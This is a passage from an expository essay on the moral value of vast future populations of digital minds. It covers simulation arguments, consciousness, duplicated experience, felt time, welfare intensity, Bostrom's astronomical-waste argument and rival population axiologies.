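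His best reply is that the argument is contentious and that the Self-Indication Assumption cancels it. Suppose two futures start out equally likely, one with 200 billion people in total and one with 10^42. The chance of being among the first 100 billion people is 1/2 in the small future and 10^-31 in the large one, which favours the small future by 5 × 10^30 to 1. But the Self-Indication Assumption favours the large future by the same factor, because it has that many times more people we might have been.

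Anyone who uses this rule to dismiss the Doomsday Argument should also accept what Olson and Ord concluded from the rule, that expansion between galaxies is probably slow or rare. The Doomsday Argument also doesn't specify whom to count, so it is unclear whether digital people should be counted in the same birth order as biological ones.

### The simulation argument

Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* uses the same figures for computing power as his population estimates do. He concludes that at least one of three claims is true: humans will very probably go extinct before reaching a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation.

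A large future population of digital people doesn't by itself suggest that we are simulated, because they might know they are digital and live very differently from us. But only a tiny share of them would have to be in simulations of the past to outnumber the real people of the past. If the galaxy held 10^42 lives, a share of 10^-31 would be 100 billion people, as many as have been born so far.

This could greatly reduce the number of lives that lie ahead of us. Suppose a mature civilisation runs M lives, and a share a of them are simulations of people in our position. Treating ourselves as equally likely to be any of these people, the chance that we are among the originals is about 10^11/(a × M). If we are, M lives lie ahead, so the expected number ahead of us is

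M × 10^11/(a × M) = 10^11/a,

assuming that our own simulation would end before anything comparable happened inside it. The size of the galaxy cancels out. If 1% of lives were simulations of the past, the answer would be 10^13 for any large M. The digital lives would still exist, but they would probably belong to our simulators' future and not to ours. An estimator who expects 10^42 lives ahead of us must therefore assume that almost nobody would ever simulate the past.

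Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard argue that there may be fewer simulated people than it seems. They write the fraction of people who are simulated as x/(1 + x), where x is the number of simulated people per real one. To get x, they multiply the share of people with access to advanced computers, the share of computing those people spend on simulated minds, and the number of brains each could simulate. They calculate that a computer weighing as much as a brain could run 1.4 × 10^25 brains if it used a billionth of the computing power that quantum physics allows. Unless the computer were reversible, this would take at least 4 × 10^20 watts at 300 K, about a millionth of the Sun's output. But x would be enormous even with much worse computers.

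They then divide x by 1 + C, where C is the computing needed to simulate a person's surroundings relative to the computing needed to simulate the person, and multiply the result by the efficiency of the simulation. If simulated people build their own advanced computers, the original machine has to do that computing too. C is then at least as large as the original x, so each level of simulation can hold fewer people than the efficiency times the number in the level above. If every simulated step takes at least two physical steps, real people outnumber simulated ones even when simulations run inside other simulations.

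This works only if the simulators let their worlds reach that stage and keep supplying the extra computing. They could save a great deal of power by stopping each simulation before its inhabitants build such machines. C would then stay small, and simulated people could vastly outnumber real ones after all.

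## How much one digital mind counts morally

Valuing 10^45 digital lives as much as 10^45 good human lives rests on several assumptions. A program must be able to matter morally, and identical runs of it must count separately. A century must be measured by the mind's experience of time, however fast the computer runs. Each life must contain about as much welfare as a good human life, and that welfare must be positive. If any of these assumptions is false, the total value changes even though the number of lives stays the same.

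### Whether a program could matter

People who think digital people would matter morally usually do so because they expect digital people to have experiences. Most of them are functionalists, who hold that a mental state depends on what the parts of a system do, not on what they are made of. The best-known argument for this is a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers, which Brian Tomasik retells in *Which Computations Do I Care About?*. In it, scientists replace the neurons in someone's brain, one at a time, with silicon ones that behave exactly the same way. The person therefore acts as before, and still says that the coffee smells good and the tooth hurts. If silicon couldn't support consciousness, the smell and the ache would have to fade away without the person noticing, or vanish suddenly when one particular neuron was replaced. Neither seems credible, so the finished silicon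 brain is presumably conscious.

The argument works only if a chip could copy everything about a neuron that matters to experience. People who tie consciousness to biology deny this. They think consciousness may depend on something living tissue does besides sending signals, such as keeping itself alive. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Functionalists reply that a simulated calculator really does add, and they think consciousness is more like addition than like rain.

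The replacement story also ends with a physical network of silicon neurons, whereas most digital people would be programs on general-purpose computers. This difference is crucial under integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed. The theory identifies consciousness with how strongly a system's physical parts constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Its supporters conclude that an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect emulation of a brain, but that a chip physically wired like a brain might have a lot. If they are right, population estimates would have to assume special hardware, and many minds could not share one processor. The theory is controversial, partly because it implies that a large grid of simple logic gates could be highly conscious while computing nothing of interest.

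Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The median estimates were a 90% chance that a computer could in principle have experiences and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one that does. The median chance of a digital mind by 2040 was 50% among the AI specialists but 15% among the forecasters. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably has too many people who take digital minds seriously.

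The 90% is the chance that digital people could be conscious at all, not the share of them who would be. If biology isn't necessary, faithful emulations all over the galaxy could be conscious, and if it is necessary, none would be. So anyone who accepts the median estimate should also accept a one in ten chance that the whole 10^45 has no moral value, unless a mind can matter without being conscious.

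Some philosophers think a digital mind could have welfare without having experiences. It might have desires that others could frustrate, or gain goods such as knowledge that improve a life whether or not anyone feels them. But a chess program's goal of winning might then count too, so some philosophers require more sophisticated abilities, such as reflecting on one's own reasons. Caviola and Saad's respondents gave a median chance of only 10% that a computer could have welfare without experience, though the researchers suspect that the arguments for this view deserve more attention than they got.

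If a digital person is conscious, it is hard to justify giving them a lower moral status than a human. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. This seems right for an emulation, but applying it assumes the emulation is conscious. The principle also leaves open the status of minds unlike ours. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that moral status comes in degrees. If so, a digital mind with greater abilities than ours might have a higher status, and its interests would then count for more than ours even if they were no stronger.

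### A thousand runs of the same program

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences that feel the same or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. Under Unification, the second brain adds no experience.

Bostrom argues for Duplication, the view that two brains in identical states have two separate experiences, mainly by showing what follows from denying it. Under Unification, the view that they share a single experience, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so avoiding pain would be no reason not to copy it. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain exists somewhere by chance. If Unification were true, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience would already exist. If instead some brain states occurred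 only once, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it reached such a state, and stop at 10:34.

Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. In an infinite universe, some astronomers will by chance measure the temperature of space as 3.1 K when it is 2.7 K. We can trust a reading of 2.7 K because far more observers get it. If identical experiences were a single experience, there would be about as many experiences of the wrong reading as of the right one.

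Arnold Zuboff, a philosopher who defends Unification, imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs. Surgeons swap matching parts until the brains have changed places. Someone who began at one end finishes at the other without ever jumping across the table, so Zuboff concludes that this person was at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that two streams of experience could exist throughout.

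To find out when one experience becomes two, Bostrom imagines a conscious program running on a computer made of copper wires. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthways through every wire, memory cell and logic gate, leaving two complete computers side by side. Bostrom concludes that the insulation creates the second mind, because from then on a fault in one half has no effect on the other. Moving the halves apart later can't create it, since each already works without the other.

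In this idealised machine, the two halves together use no more current than the original, but they have twice as much experience. The number of minds per joule would therefore depend partly on how thick the original wires were. This wouldn't raise totals that already assume the Landauer limit, because a machine at that limit has no spare thickness to divide.

If engineers duplicate every gate but join each pair of outputs before the next gate, there is still only one mind, since a single gate does too little to support any experience. As the copies run separately for longer before their outputs are joined, parts of a second stream of experience appear. This could matter for a computer that has to work for billions of years, which might do every calculation three times and take a majority vote to catch errors. By Bostrom's criterion, the computer would run one mind if it voted after every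 step and three if it voted once a day.

Bostrom suggests that a computer with unreliable parts could support a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85. Suppose that each of its gates works correctly only 99% of the time but that, by luck, every gate works correctly during one run of the mind. If we imagine less and less reliable gates, we end up with a random-number generator that happened to produce the right sequence. Bostrom sees no point at which the experience could suddenly vanish, so he suggests that its quantity shrinks smoothly, though it wouldn't feel any fainter. In *Quantity of experience*, he adds that this affects what we should learn from neuron replacement, because a person's experience could dwindle in quantity as silicon parts replaced their neurons, without the person ever noticing.

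Unification would reduce a population estimate only where two or more runs of a mind match exactly. Two copies of a person diverge as soon as one reads a different message, so lives spent among other people would mostly be unique. Exact repeats would be common only if somebody made them on purpose, for instance by running the same blissful hour a trillion times.

It is also unclear where one digital mind ends and another begins. Shiller, Chalmers and the philosopher Christopher Register all published work on this problem in 2025. The individual behind a chatbot could be the stored model, the copy running on a particular group of chips, or each separate conversation, and for a popular chatbot the resulting counts could differ by a factor of millions. Caviola and Saad looked for a rule for their survey but found none suitable. One of their respondents thought that today's language models may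 well have experiences, scattered in small amounts across many brief moments. Another pictured all of one company's data centres as a single mind.

### Fast minds and clock time

The population totals count a century of subjective time as a full life, however fast the mind runs. Shulman and Bostrom agree that subjective time is the right measure, which implies that an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would gain a thousand times as much welfare per hour of clock time as a human.

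In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2023) argues that no known account of felt duration makes it matter in itself. He distinguishes felt duration from beliefs about time, since someone who is in pain for six minutes but thinks it was five is no better off. A pain that feels longer must differ in the experience itself, and he considers two theories of how.

One theory holds that how long an experience feels depends on how fast a person's thoughts run compared with outside events. Reports from accidents fit this theory. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds, and most people interviewed after such dangers said that their thoughts had sped up. But Mogensen argues that a pain is no worse simply because more thoughts go by while it lasts. It would be worse only if the racing thoughts also changed the pain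 itself, for example by making it more intense.

The other theory says that consciousness comes in separate frames, as a film does, and that more frames per second means more felt time. Mogensen objects that continuous consciousness also seems possible. A continuous mind would have no number of frames, or one long frame, or infinitely many, so comparing its pain with ours by counting frames would give absurd results. Frames might still matter if there were unconscious gaps between them that a faster mind could fill. If a frame lasts x milliseconds and a gap y, filling every gap would make a pain worse by a factor of at most

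(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x.

If frames and gaps were the same length, the pain could at most double. For a millionfold speed-up to make each hour of pain a million times worse, we would have to be conscious for only a millionth of our waking lives. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

When they think about simulations, many people find it more convincing to measure an experience's value by felt time rather than clock time. Mogensen imagines a woman, Simone, whose brain activity is fully recorded throughout her life. After her death, engineers use the recording to run emulations of her, some lasting less than an hour and others decades. Every run performs the same computation and feels the same to her, so it is natural to think that they are all equally good for her.

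Mogensen replies that to call two runs indistinguishable, we need a way to match the moments of one with the moments of the other. Matching them by the clock makes the runs differ, and matching them by felt time assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. Allowing any matching doesn't work either. If two minds with almost no memory feel the same constant pain, one for one second and the other for two, we can pair every moment of the longer pain with an identical moment of the shorter one, but the longer pain is surely worse. Mogensen also rejects the argument that time can't matter because a computation is only a sequence of states. He thinks that leaving out time is a known weakness of such models.

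He doesn't claim to have shown that clock time is the right measure, and suggests that perhaps neither kind of time matters in itself. A civilisation of digital people could run everyone a thousand times slower for no more energy per life, so that each life lasted 100,000 years by the clock. Oddly, if clock time measured welfare, this would create a thousand times as much welfare without adding any thoughts. The clock-time view could therefore raise an estimate of total welfare as well as lower it.

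Mogensen's argument is also mainly about pleasure and pain. Friendships and discoveries seem to get their value from what happens in them, so speed should worry a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, more than it worries someone who values friendships and discoveries. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the choice between felt and clock time as an open question.

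### Minds that get more welfare from the same energy

Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare a super-beneficiary. They list nine ways digital minds might become super-beneficiaries, but not all of them should change a population estimate. Fast copying and a low cost of living are among the reasons a star could support so many digital people, so using them to raise the value of each life would count them twice. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that their paper seems to confuse one mind outweighing a human with many minds doing so together. High speed is also on the list, but it doesn't give more subjective time per joule.

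The other ways could make each life more valuable. Evolution gave humans pleasure only where it helped them to reproduce, and boredom and tolerance soon dull it. Designers could leave out these limits, and might also create pleasures more intense than any human has felt. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that our worst pains are stronger than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal or sex act affects those chances as much. A designed mind could have pleasures as strong as those pains.

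If welfare consists in getting what one wants, designers could make minds whose desires are very easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. It is harder to say what it would mean for a mind to have superhumanly strong desires, because the usual mathematical theory of choice measures the strength of a desire only against the same person's other desires. Comparing two people requires a further rule, and one that weights all agents equally would count a digital thermostat as much as a person. On theories that value achievement or knowledge, digital minds could fare better than humans because they could pursue larger projects without losing motivation.

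The total welfare that a given amount of hardware can support also depends on the size of each mind. Suppose a mind that uses c times as much computation as a human has c^a times the capacity for welfare. The same hardware can run only 1/c as many of these minds, so the total changes by a factor of c^(a−1). If a is 0.5, minds a hundredth of our size would have ten times as much total welfare as human-sized minds. If a is 1.5, minds a hundred times our size would. Human-sized minds would yield the most welfare only if a happened to drop from above 1 to below 1 near our own size, which Shulman and Bostrom consider a suspicious coincidence.

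Caviola and Saad asked respondents how soon the total welfare capacity of digital minds might grow. Total welfare capacity here means how much all digital minds with at least roughly human capacity could together benefit or be harmed. Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040.

| Combined capacity equal to that of | Median years after the first digital mind | Mean years, leaving out "never" |
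|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 | 13 |
| 1 million humans | 2 | 33 |
| 1 billion humans | 5 | 89 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | 498 |

The means are much longer because a few people expected growth to take hundreds or thousands of years. Those who expected fast growth argued mainly that anyone with enough hardware to create one digital mind could run many. A trillion minds that each needed 10^15 operations per second would need 10^27 in all, which one respondent thought might be available from the start. Even a trillion is far fewer than the 10^23 digital people Newberry estimates for a single star, so we can infer little about a settled galaxy from the survey.

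Respondents didn't expect super-beneficiaries, minds with over 1,000 times human capacity, to account for much of all digital welfare in the first ten years. Their median estimate was 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero. Some doubted that comparing welfare between such different minds makes sense.

### Whether the lives would be good

Digital minds with a large capacity for welfare would also have a large capacity for suffering. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom assumes that the future lives would be worth living, and calls this a weak assumption. He says that people commonly suppose even present human lives are typically worth living, and that a civilisation able to settle the supercluster would probably be able to provide the minimal conditions for a good life. But a civilisation able to give digital people good lives may not be willing to. Shulman and Bostrom warn against treating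 digital minds as we now treat animals, many of which suffer terrible abuse.

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considers the most extreme case. He calls computing hardware optimised to produce the most pleasure per joule "hedonium", and hardware optimised to produce the most pain "dolorium". A hedonist could estimate the value of a settled galaxy as

energy spent on hedonium × H − energy spent on dolorium × D,

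where H is the pleasure per joule of hedonium and D is the pain per joule of dolorium. Ordinary lives would hardly affect the result. Shulman expects H and D to be equal, because pleasure and pain make similar demands on memory, decision-making and conscious reflection. If so, a civilisation that spent 2% of its energy on hedonium and 1% on dolorium would come out well ahead, and even weak benevolence would be enough to make the future good. Unification would change this dramatically, since a galaxy full of identical hedonium might then contain only one experience.

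In a comment on the post, Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful states may be easier to produce than pleasant ones. The reply was that evolution links pain to damage, but a designed mind doesn't need that link. That seems right for isolated programs, although nobody has built such minds. Knutsson's (2017) response doesn't dispute that beings could feel more pleasure and pain than humans can. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* raises a different doubt. If we act mainly to get rid of unmet needs, there may be no pleasure beyond complete contentment, and then nothing could be as good as the worst suffering is bad.

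Ordinary digital lives could also turn out badly. People may use digital minds as tools and give them monotonous work without realising that they can suffer. Caviola and Saad's respondents also worried that training might involve intense, unpleasant experiences. Their median estimate was that only 37% of the digital minds existing ten years after the first would have been created intentionally. Nobody would have designed the others to be happy. Accurate simulations of history would include its famines and wars.

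Owners might also delete digital minds whenever a better version came out. Estimators define a life as a century, so 10^45 lives could be 5 × 10^48 minds that each exist for a week. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if dying young is bad in itself, this turnover would add a great deal of harm that a total measured in centuries leaves out.

One of Shulman's readers suggested that a group competing for resources might threaten to create extreme suffering to extort them from groups that cared about preventing it. Another asked whether such threats would be any more common than promises of extreme pleasure. The first reader also thought that settlers who spent their resources on bliss would lose out to those who spent them on reproduction, which would keep both hedonium and dolorium rare.

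Digital minds might be able to edit out their own suffering, and happier ones might do better work. But in *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Tomasik finds it unlikely that our robot descendants would be altruistic enough to build minds that run on different degrees of bliss instead of pleasure and pain. Caviola and Saad asked about digital welfare in the first ten years, and 20% of the 52 people who answered expected it to be negative overall. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4, only slightly better than neutral.

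### A worked example

The table starts from Newberry's printed total of 10^45 lives and assumes that every added good life adds value. The multipliers are invented. The third column applies each multiplier to 10^45 separately, and the last column applies them one after another. The bottom row replaces the row above it.

| Assumption | Multiplier | This change alone | All changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
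| Status: a 50% chance that minds on computers matter | 0.5 | 5 × 10^44 | 5 × 10^44 |
| Duplication: nine in ten lives belong to sets of a thousand identical runs, and each set counts once | 0.1 | 10^44 | 5 × 10^43 |
| Intensity: every life, good or bad, has 1,000 times as much at stake as a human one | 1,000 | 10^48 | 5 × 10^46 |
| Sign: 10% of lives are as bad as the rest are good | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 8 × 10^44 | 4 × 10^46 |
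| Sign: 10% of lives are bad, and each is 20 times as bad as a good one is good | 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 | −1.1 × 10^45 | −5.5 × 10^46 |

Doubts about moral status and duplication shrink the total, and greater intensity enlarges it. Only the assumption in the last row makes the total negative, and the intensity multiplier then makes it a thousand times worse. If each bad life is k times as bad as a good one is good, the total turns negative once more than 1/(1 + k) of lives are bad. That threshold is 50% when k is 1, about 5% when k is 20, and 0.1% when k is 1,000. Someone who thinks suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness would use a higher k.

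The table also applies the same discounts to good and bad lives. If all the bad lives in the last row were among the identical runs, counting each set once would remove nearly all the suffering, and the total would be positive again. If all the good lives were among the identical runs instead, bad lives would outweigh good ones by about a hundred to one, even with k equal to 1.

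## Whether total value grows with the number of minds

A galaxy full of good digital lives is worth more than a small, happy population on Earth only if adding good lives makes the world better. The best-known argument that relies on this is in Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", the source of the figure of 10^38 lives lost per century of delay. Its steps are:

1. People could settle the Virgo Supercluster and support an enormous number of lives there.
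2. Those lives would be worth living, and each would add value.
3. The value adds up without limit. A life counts for no less because many others exist or because it comes later.
4. Every year of delay therefore wastes a huge amount of value, and never settling at all would waste vastly more.
5. Galaxies last so long that any delay people could realistically cause would lose only a tiny share of the total, whereas extinction would lose all of it.

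Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should care far more about whether settlement ever happens than about when.

### Safety and speed

According to Bostrom, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Suppose the stars stay usable for T years and support the same amount of value in each. A delay of d years then loses d/T of the total, and cutting the risk by one percentage point gains 1% of it. The two balance when

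d = 0.01 × T,

which is 10 million years if T is a billion. Other ways of measuring the loss favour safety even more. If the reachable universe shrinks by one part in 5 billion each year, as Ord calculates, losing 1% of it takes about 50 million years. Pablo and Leo, on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, cite a rough argument by Paul Christiano that the loss should be at most about one part in 10 billion per year, because the universe is about 10 billion years old. A decade of delay would then lose a billionth of the total, whereas a 0.1% risk of catastrophe loses a thousandth.

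The comparison assumes that waiting is safe. At Ord's natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving a 10-million-year delay. A delay of only 10,000 years would cancel the whole percentage point. Under a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), it is worth delaying a dangerous technological step as long as the chance of getting through it safely grows by a larger percentage each year than the background risk. If that chance grows by 1% of itself each year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, people should wait.

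### How far Bostrom relaxes his conditions

Bostrom says the argument works even for people whose idea of welfare is broad enough to include relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, provided they count each life fully and don't discount the future. He then relaxes both conditions. The argument could still hold if part of a future's value came from diversity, which might grow more and more slowly as the population rises, as long as another significant part kept growing with each added life. He says it could also hold with some discounting of future goods.

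He seems right about diversity. With discounting, the loss from never settling space is still enormous, but reducing risk no longer justifies a long delay. At a discount rate of 1% a year, 10^25 people living around the Sun a thousand years from now would count for as much as 4 × 10^20 people today. But each year of delay would reduce the future's value by 1%, so lowering risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of one year instead of 10 million.

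Greaves and colleagues give a good reason not to discount future welfare at all. Suppose you can save either one person from torture in ten years or two people from torture in a hundred years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the two later victims together count for only 0.8 times as much as the earlier one. Discounting therefore implies that you should save the one, which seems clearly wrong.

### The same futures on seven views

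Philosophers disagree much more about step 3 than about discounting. To compare their views, imagine three futures, with welfare measured so that zero is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it:

- In Home, 100 people have a welfare of 80 each.
- In Settled, the same 100 people live alongside 10,000 digital people at 20, who between them live 1,000 different kinds of life.
- In Packed, the same 100 people live alongside a million identical digital people at 1.

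| View | How to score a future | Home | Settled | Packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Add up everyone's welfare | 8,000 | 208,000 | 1,008,000 |
| Average | Divide the total by the number of people | 80 | 20.6 | 1.0 |
| Critical-level | Subtract 10 from each life, then add up | 7,000 | 107,000 | −8,993,000 |
| Variable-value | Multiply the average by 1,000n/(n + 1,000), where n is the number of people | 7,300 | 18,700 | 1,000 |
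| Person-affecting | Count only the 100 people who exist in every case | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Ceiling | Total ÷ (total + 8,000) | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Variety | Count each kind of life once | 8,000 | 28,000 | 8,001 |

The critical level, ceiling and formulas are only examples, and scores are comparable only within a row. Packed comes first on the total view and, narrowly, on the ceiling view. Home comes first on the average view, and Settled comes first on the critical-level, variable-value and variety views. The three tie on the person-affecting view.

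The average view makes the size of a future population nearly irrelevant. Suppose the 100 billion people born so far had an average welfare of 80. Adding a trillion digital people at 90 would raise the average to 89.1, and adding 10^42 of them would raise it only to 90. Few philosophers accept this view, because it can count adding miserable people as an improvement. If everybody alive had a welfare of −100, creating more people at −90 would raise the average.

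A critical-level view blocks Packed by requiring a life to reach some positive level before it adds value. The result then depends on where one life ends and the next begins. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* points out that, on such a view, a future of happy but very short-lived beings could be worse than nothing. In the table's terms, a digital person who lives for a century at 80 scores 70. If the same computer instead runs about 5,200 separate minds for a week each, just as happily, their welfare still totals 80, but the view subtracts 10 for each mind, giving a score of roughly −52,000.

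Critical-level views also have the cruel consequence that creating a thousand people in agony would be better than creating the million people in Packed, whose lives are all slightly good. The thousand people, at −100 each, would score −110,000 in total, and Packed scores lower than that.

### Whether a life that never happens is a loss

Some critics object to counting possible lives. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued that morality is about making people happy, and that it gives us no reason to make more happy people. On this view, if nobody settles the galaxy and 10^42 lives never happen, no one is harmed, however good those lives would have been.

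Johann Frick, a philosopher who defends a similar view, compares having children to making promises. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but the fact that you would keep it gives you no reason to make it. Likewise, if you create a digital person, you have a reason to make their life go well, but the fact that it would go well gives you no reason to create them.

This explains why most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would only suffer, but don't think a couple does anything wrong by not having a happy one. By the same reasoning, if one in a million of 10^42 digital lives in space were miserable, those 10^36 lives would make the future worse, and no amount of happiness could make up for them.

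A standard reply, due to the philosopher John Broome, is that adding a good life can't leave the world exactly as good as before. If a digital person could have a welfare of 50 or 80, and adding her at either level made no difference to the world's value, the two outcomes would be equally good. But 80 is plainly better for her than 50. Critics can answer that the world without her is neither better, worse nor equally good, because nothing settles the comparison. That is consistent, but if someone creates her and slightly harms an existing person at the same time, nothing may settle that comparison either. The harm would be a definite loss on its own, yet combined with her creation it might not make the world worse.

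Digital people create a further difficulty for the strictest person-affecting views. A designer might choose between running one population at a welfare level of 80 and an entirely different one at 20. Nobody exists in both futures, so nobody is worse off if the designer picks the second. If all that matters is how particular people fare, the choice doesn't matter, which is hard to believe.

Greaves and colleagues add that someone who sees no loss in extinction should still care about the far future. If people will exist anyway, it matters whether their living conditions are good or bad, and some decisions could shape those conditions for a very long time. This seems right, but it supports improving the future and doesn't restore Bostrom's argument for preventing extinction.

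Thorstad thinks neutrality about creating happy people may hold up even when the numbers are astronomical. He is less hopeful about several other ways of resisting the argument, such as risk aversion, if the critic accepts the estimates, because it is hard to refuse to save future lives at 14 cents each.

### What existing people have to gain

In 2003 Bostrom also considered utilitarians who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from space colonisation, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. For the six billion people alive in 2003, that was around 240 billion years, a terrible loss but one that Bostrom compared to poverty and disease. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction would be very important to these utilitarians but would not outweigh everything else.

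He thought, however, there was at least a 1% chance of a breakthrough that would let some of these people live long enough to benefit from space settlement. If more years and greater mental powers keep adding to a person's welfare, the expected gain could be astronomical even for people alive today. Speed would then matter as well as safety, because they would otherwise die of old age before they could benefit.

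Bostrom returned to this trade-off in 2026, this time for superintelligent AI. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that medicine developed by such an AI could raise this to 1,400 by holding everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching the AI immediately has a chance x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

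or when x is below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. These are limits on a choice between launching now and never launching. In models where waiting makes AI safer, the best delay is usually a few years at most unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent.

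*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't withdraw the 2003 argument. A footnote repeats its conclusion that very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk and all possible future people count. Bostrom deliberately leaves out digital minds with moral status and the interests of people who may never exist. According to a note at the top of the forum version, he had planned to analyse the question with all future generations included, but might never do so. In the discussion below it, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom writes that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it may be part of a more plausible mixed view. His later position is therefore close to his 2003 position: people who care about everyone who could exist should favour safety almost regardless of delay, while people who care only about existing people have to balance safety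 against delay.

### The repugnant conclusion and minds per joule

Packed comes out best on the total view even though nearly everyone's life in it is barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit noticed that for any population, however large and happy, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living has a higher total value. He called this the repugnant conclusion.

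A fixed supply of energy limits a civilisation's population, so the total view favours a huge population with barely good lives only if each life uses little enough energy. As with Shulman and Bostrom's larger and smaller minds, the best design is the one that produces the most welfare from the same resources. Suppose a full human-like mind uses 20 watts and has a welfare of 80, or 4 units per watt. A stripped-down mind that used 0.2 watts and had a welfare of 1 would produce 5 units per watt. The Sun could power 1.9 × 10^25 human-like minds or 1.9 × 10^27 stripped-down ones, and the stripped-down minds would have about a quarter more welfare in total. If each stripped-down mind needed 0.5 watts instead, the human-like minds would have twice the total welfare.

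Even on the total view, fitting in the most minds per joule does not necessarily create the most value. But a total utilitarian has to accept that if poor lives produced slightly more value per joule than rich ones, replacing the rich lives with poor ones would be an improvement.

Some utilitarians accept this. A life barely worth living is still good for the person living it, they say, and our intuitions about enormous numbers of people are unreliable. Others find the trade unattractive even with small numbers. In *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a universe with 999 babies born in happy regions for every one born in an unhappy region. The happy regions could create ten times as many babies with a tenth of the quality of life. This would lower the share of unhappy babies from 0.1% to 0.01% and leave the total happiness of the happy regions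 unchanged, but Yudkowsky's first reaction is that it would not be worth doing. (He says it also depends on how unhappy the unhappy regions are.)

### Whether value is proportional to resources

If each extra star supports the same number of equally good lives, the total view makes value proportional to resources. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill write in an essay for Forethought that the affectable universe has about 20 billion galaxies, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

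The essay contrasts this with a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy, largely free to live as they like, and confined to the Solar System. If value is proportional to resources, this utopia is almost worthless next to the best possible future, though most people would consider it an excellent result. With 10^21 stars in reach, a gamble that offered a 0.001% chance of using all of them ideally, and extinction otherwise, would be worth at least 10^16 times as much as the guaranteed utopia.

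A civilisation with a vast number of minds could still achieve little of the value possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that a few ways of using resources would produce far more value than almost all the others. The best use might be a planet that flourishes for ages or a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They suggest that value may depend on several factors multiplied together, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A galaxy of happy clones might then have little total value, because it could score highly on happiness but close to zero on diversity. If there are five such factors, and each is independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future achieves 1/32 of the maximum value.

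This matters for Bostrom's conclusion because improving a future in which humanity survives can be worth more than making survival more likely. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill once estimated that the expected value of the future if humanity survives is less than 1% of the maximum possible, though he has since changed his view. Suppose the figure is 1% and the chance of survival is 80%. Making survival certain would add 0.2% of the maximum value, while raising the value of surviving futures from 1% to 2% would add 0.8%.

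Someone might put a ceiling on value to avoid the gamble on the whole universe, but the effect depends on what the ceiling applies to. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe may make little practical difference. The universe beyond our reach is probably enormous and may hold many other civilisations. If it does, everything humanity could add would be a small change to a vast total, and value would rise almost in proportion to what we added. Suppose, for example, that value is U/(U + 10^20), where U is the welfare in the universe measured in galaxies' worth of good lives, and that other civilisations already supply 10^20. Our first 10 billion galaxies would then add the same value as our second 10 billion, to within about one part in 10 billion.

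The ceiling could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill then distinguish two ways to handle suffering:

- **Separate ceilings.** Good and bad things each have their own ceiling. If the common-sense utopia reaches half of the ceiling on good, an equally large amount of bad around one star reaches half of the ceiling on bad. One star system's worth of suffering would then cancel half the value of a universe full of happy people.
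- **One ceiling.** Good and bad things cancel first, and the ceiling applies to what is left. If a million galaxies of bliss exactly cancel a million galaxies of misery, adding a single star with a common-sense utopia turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

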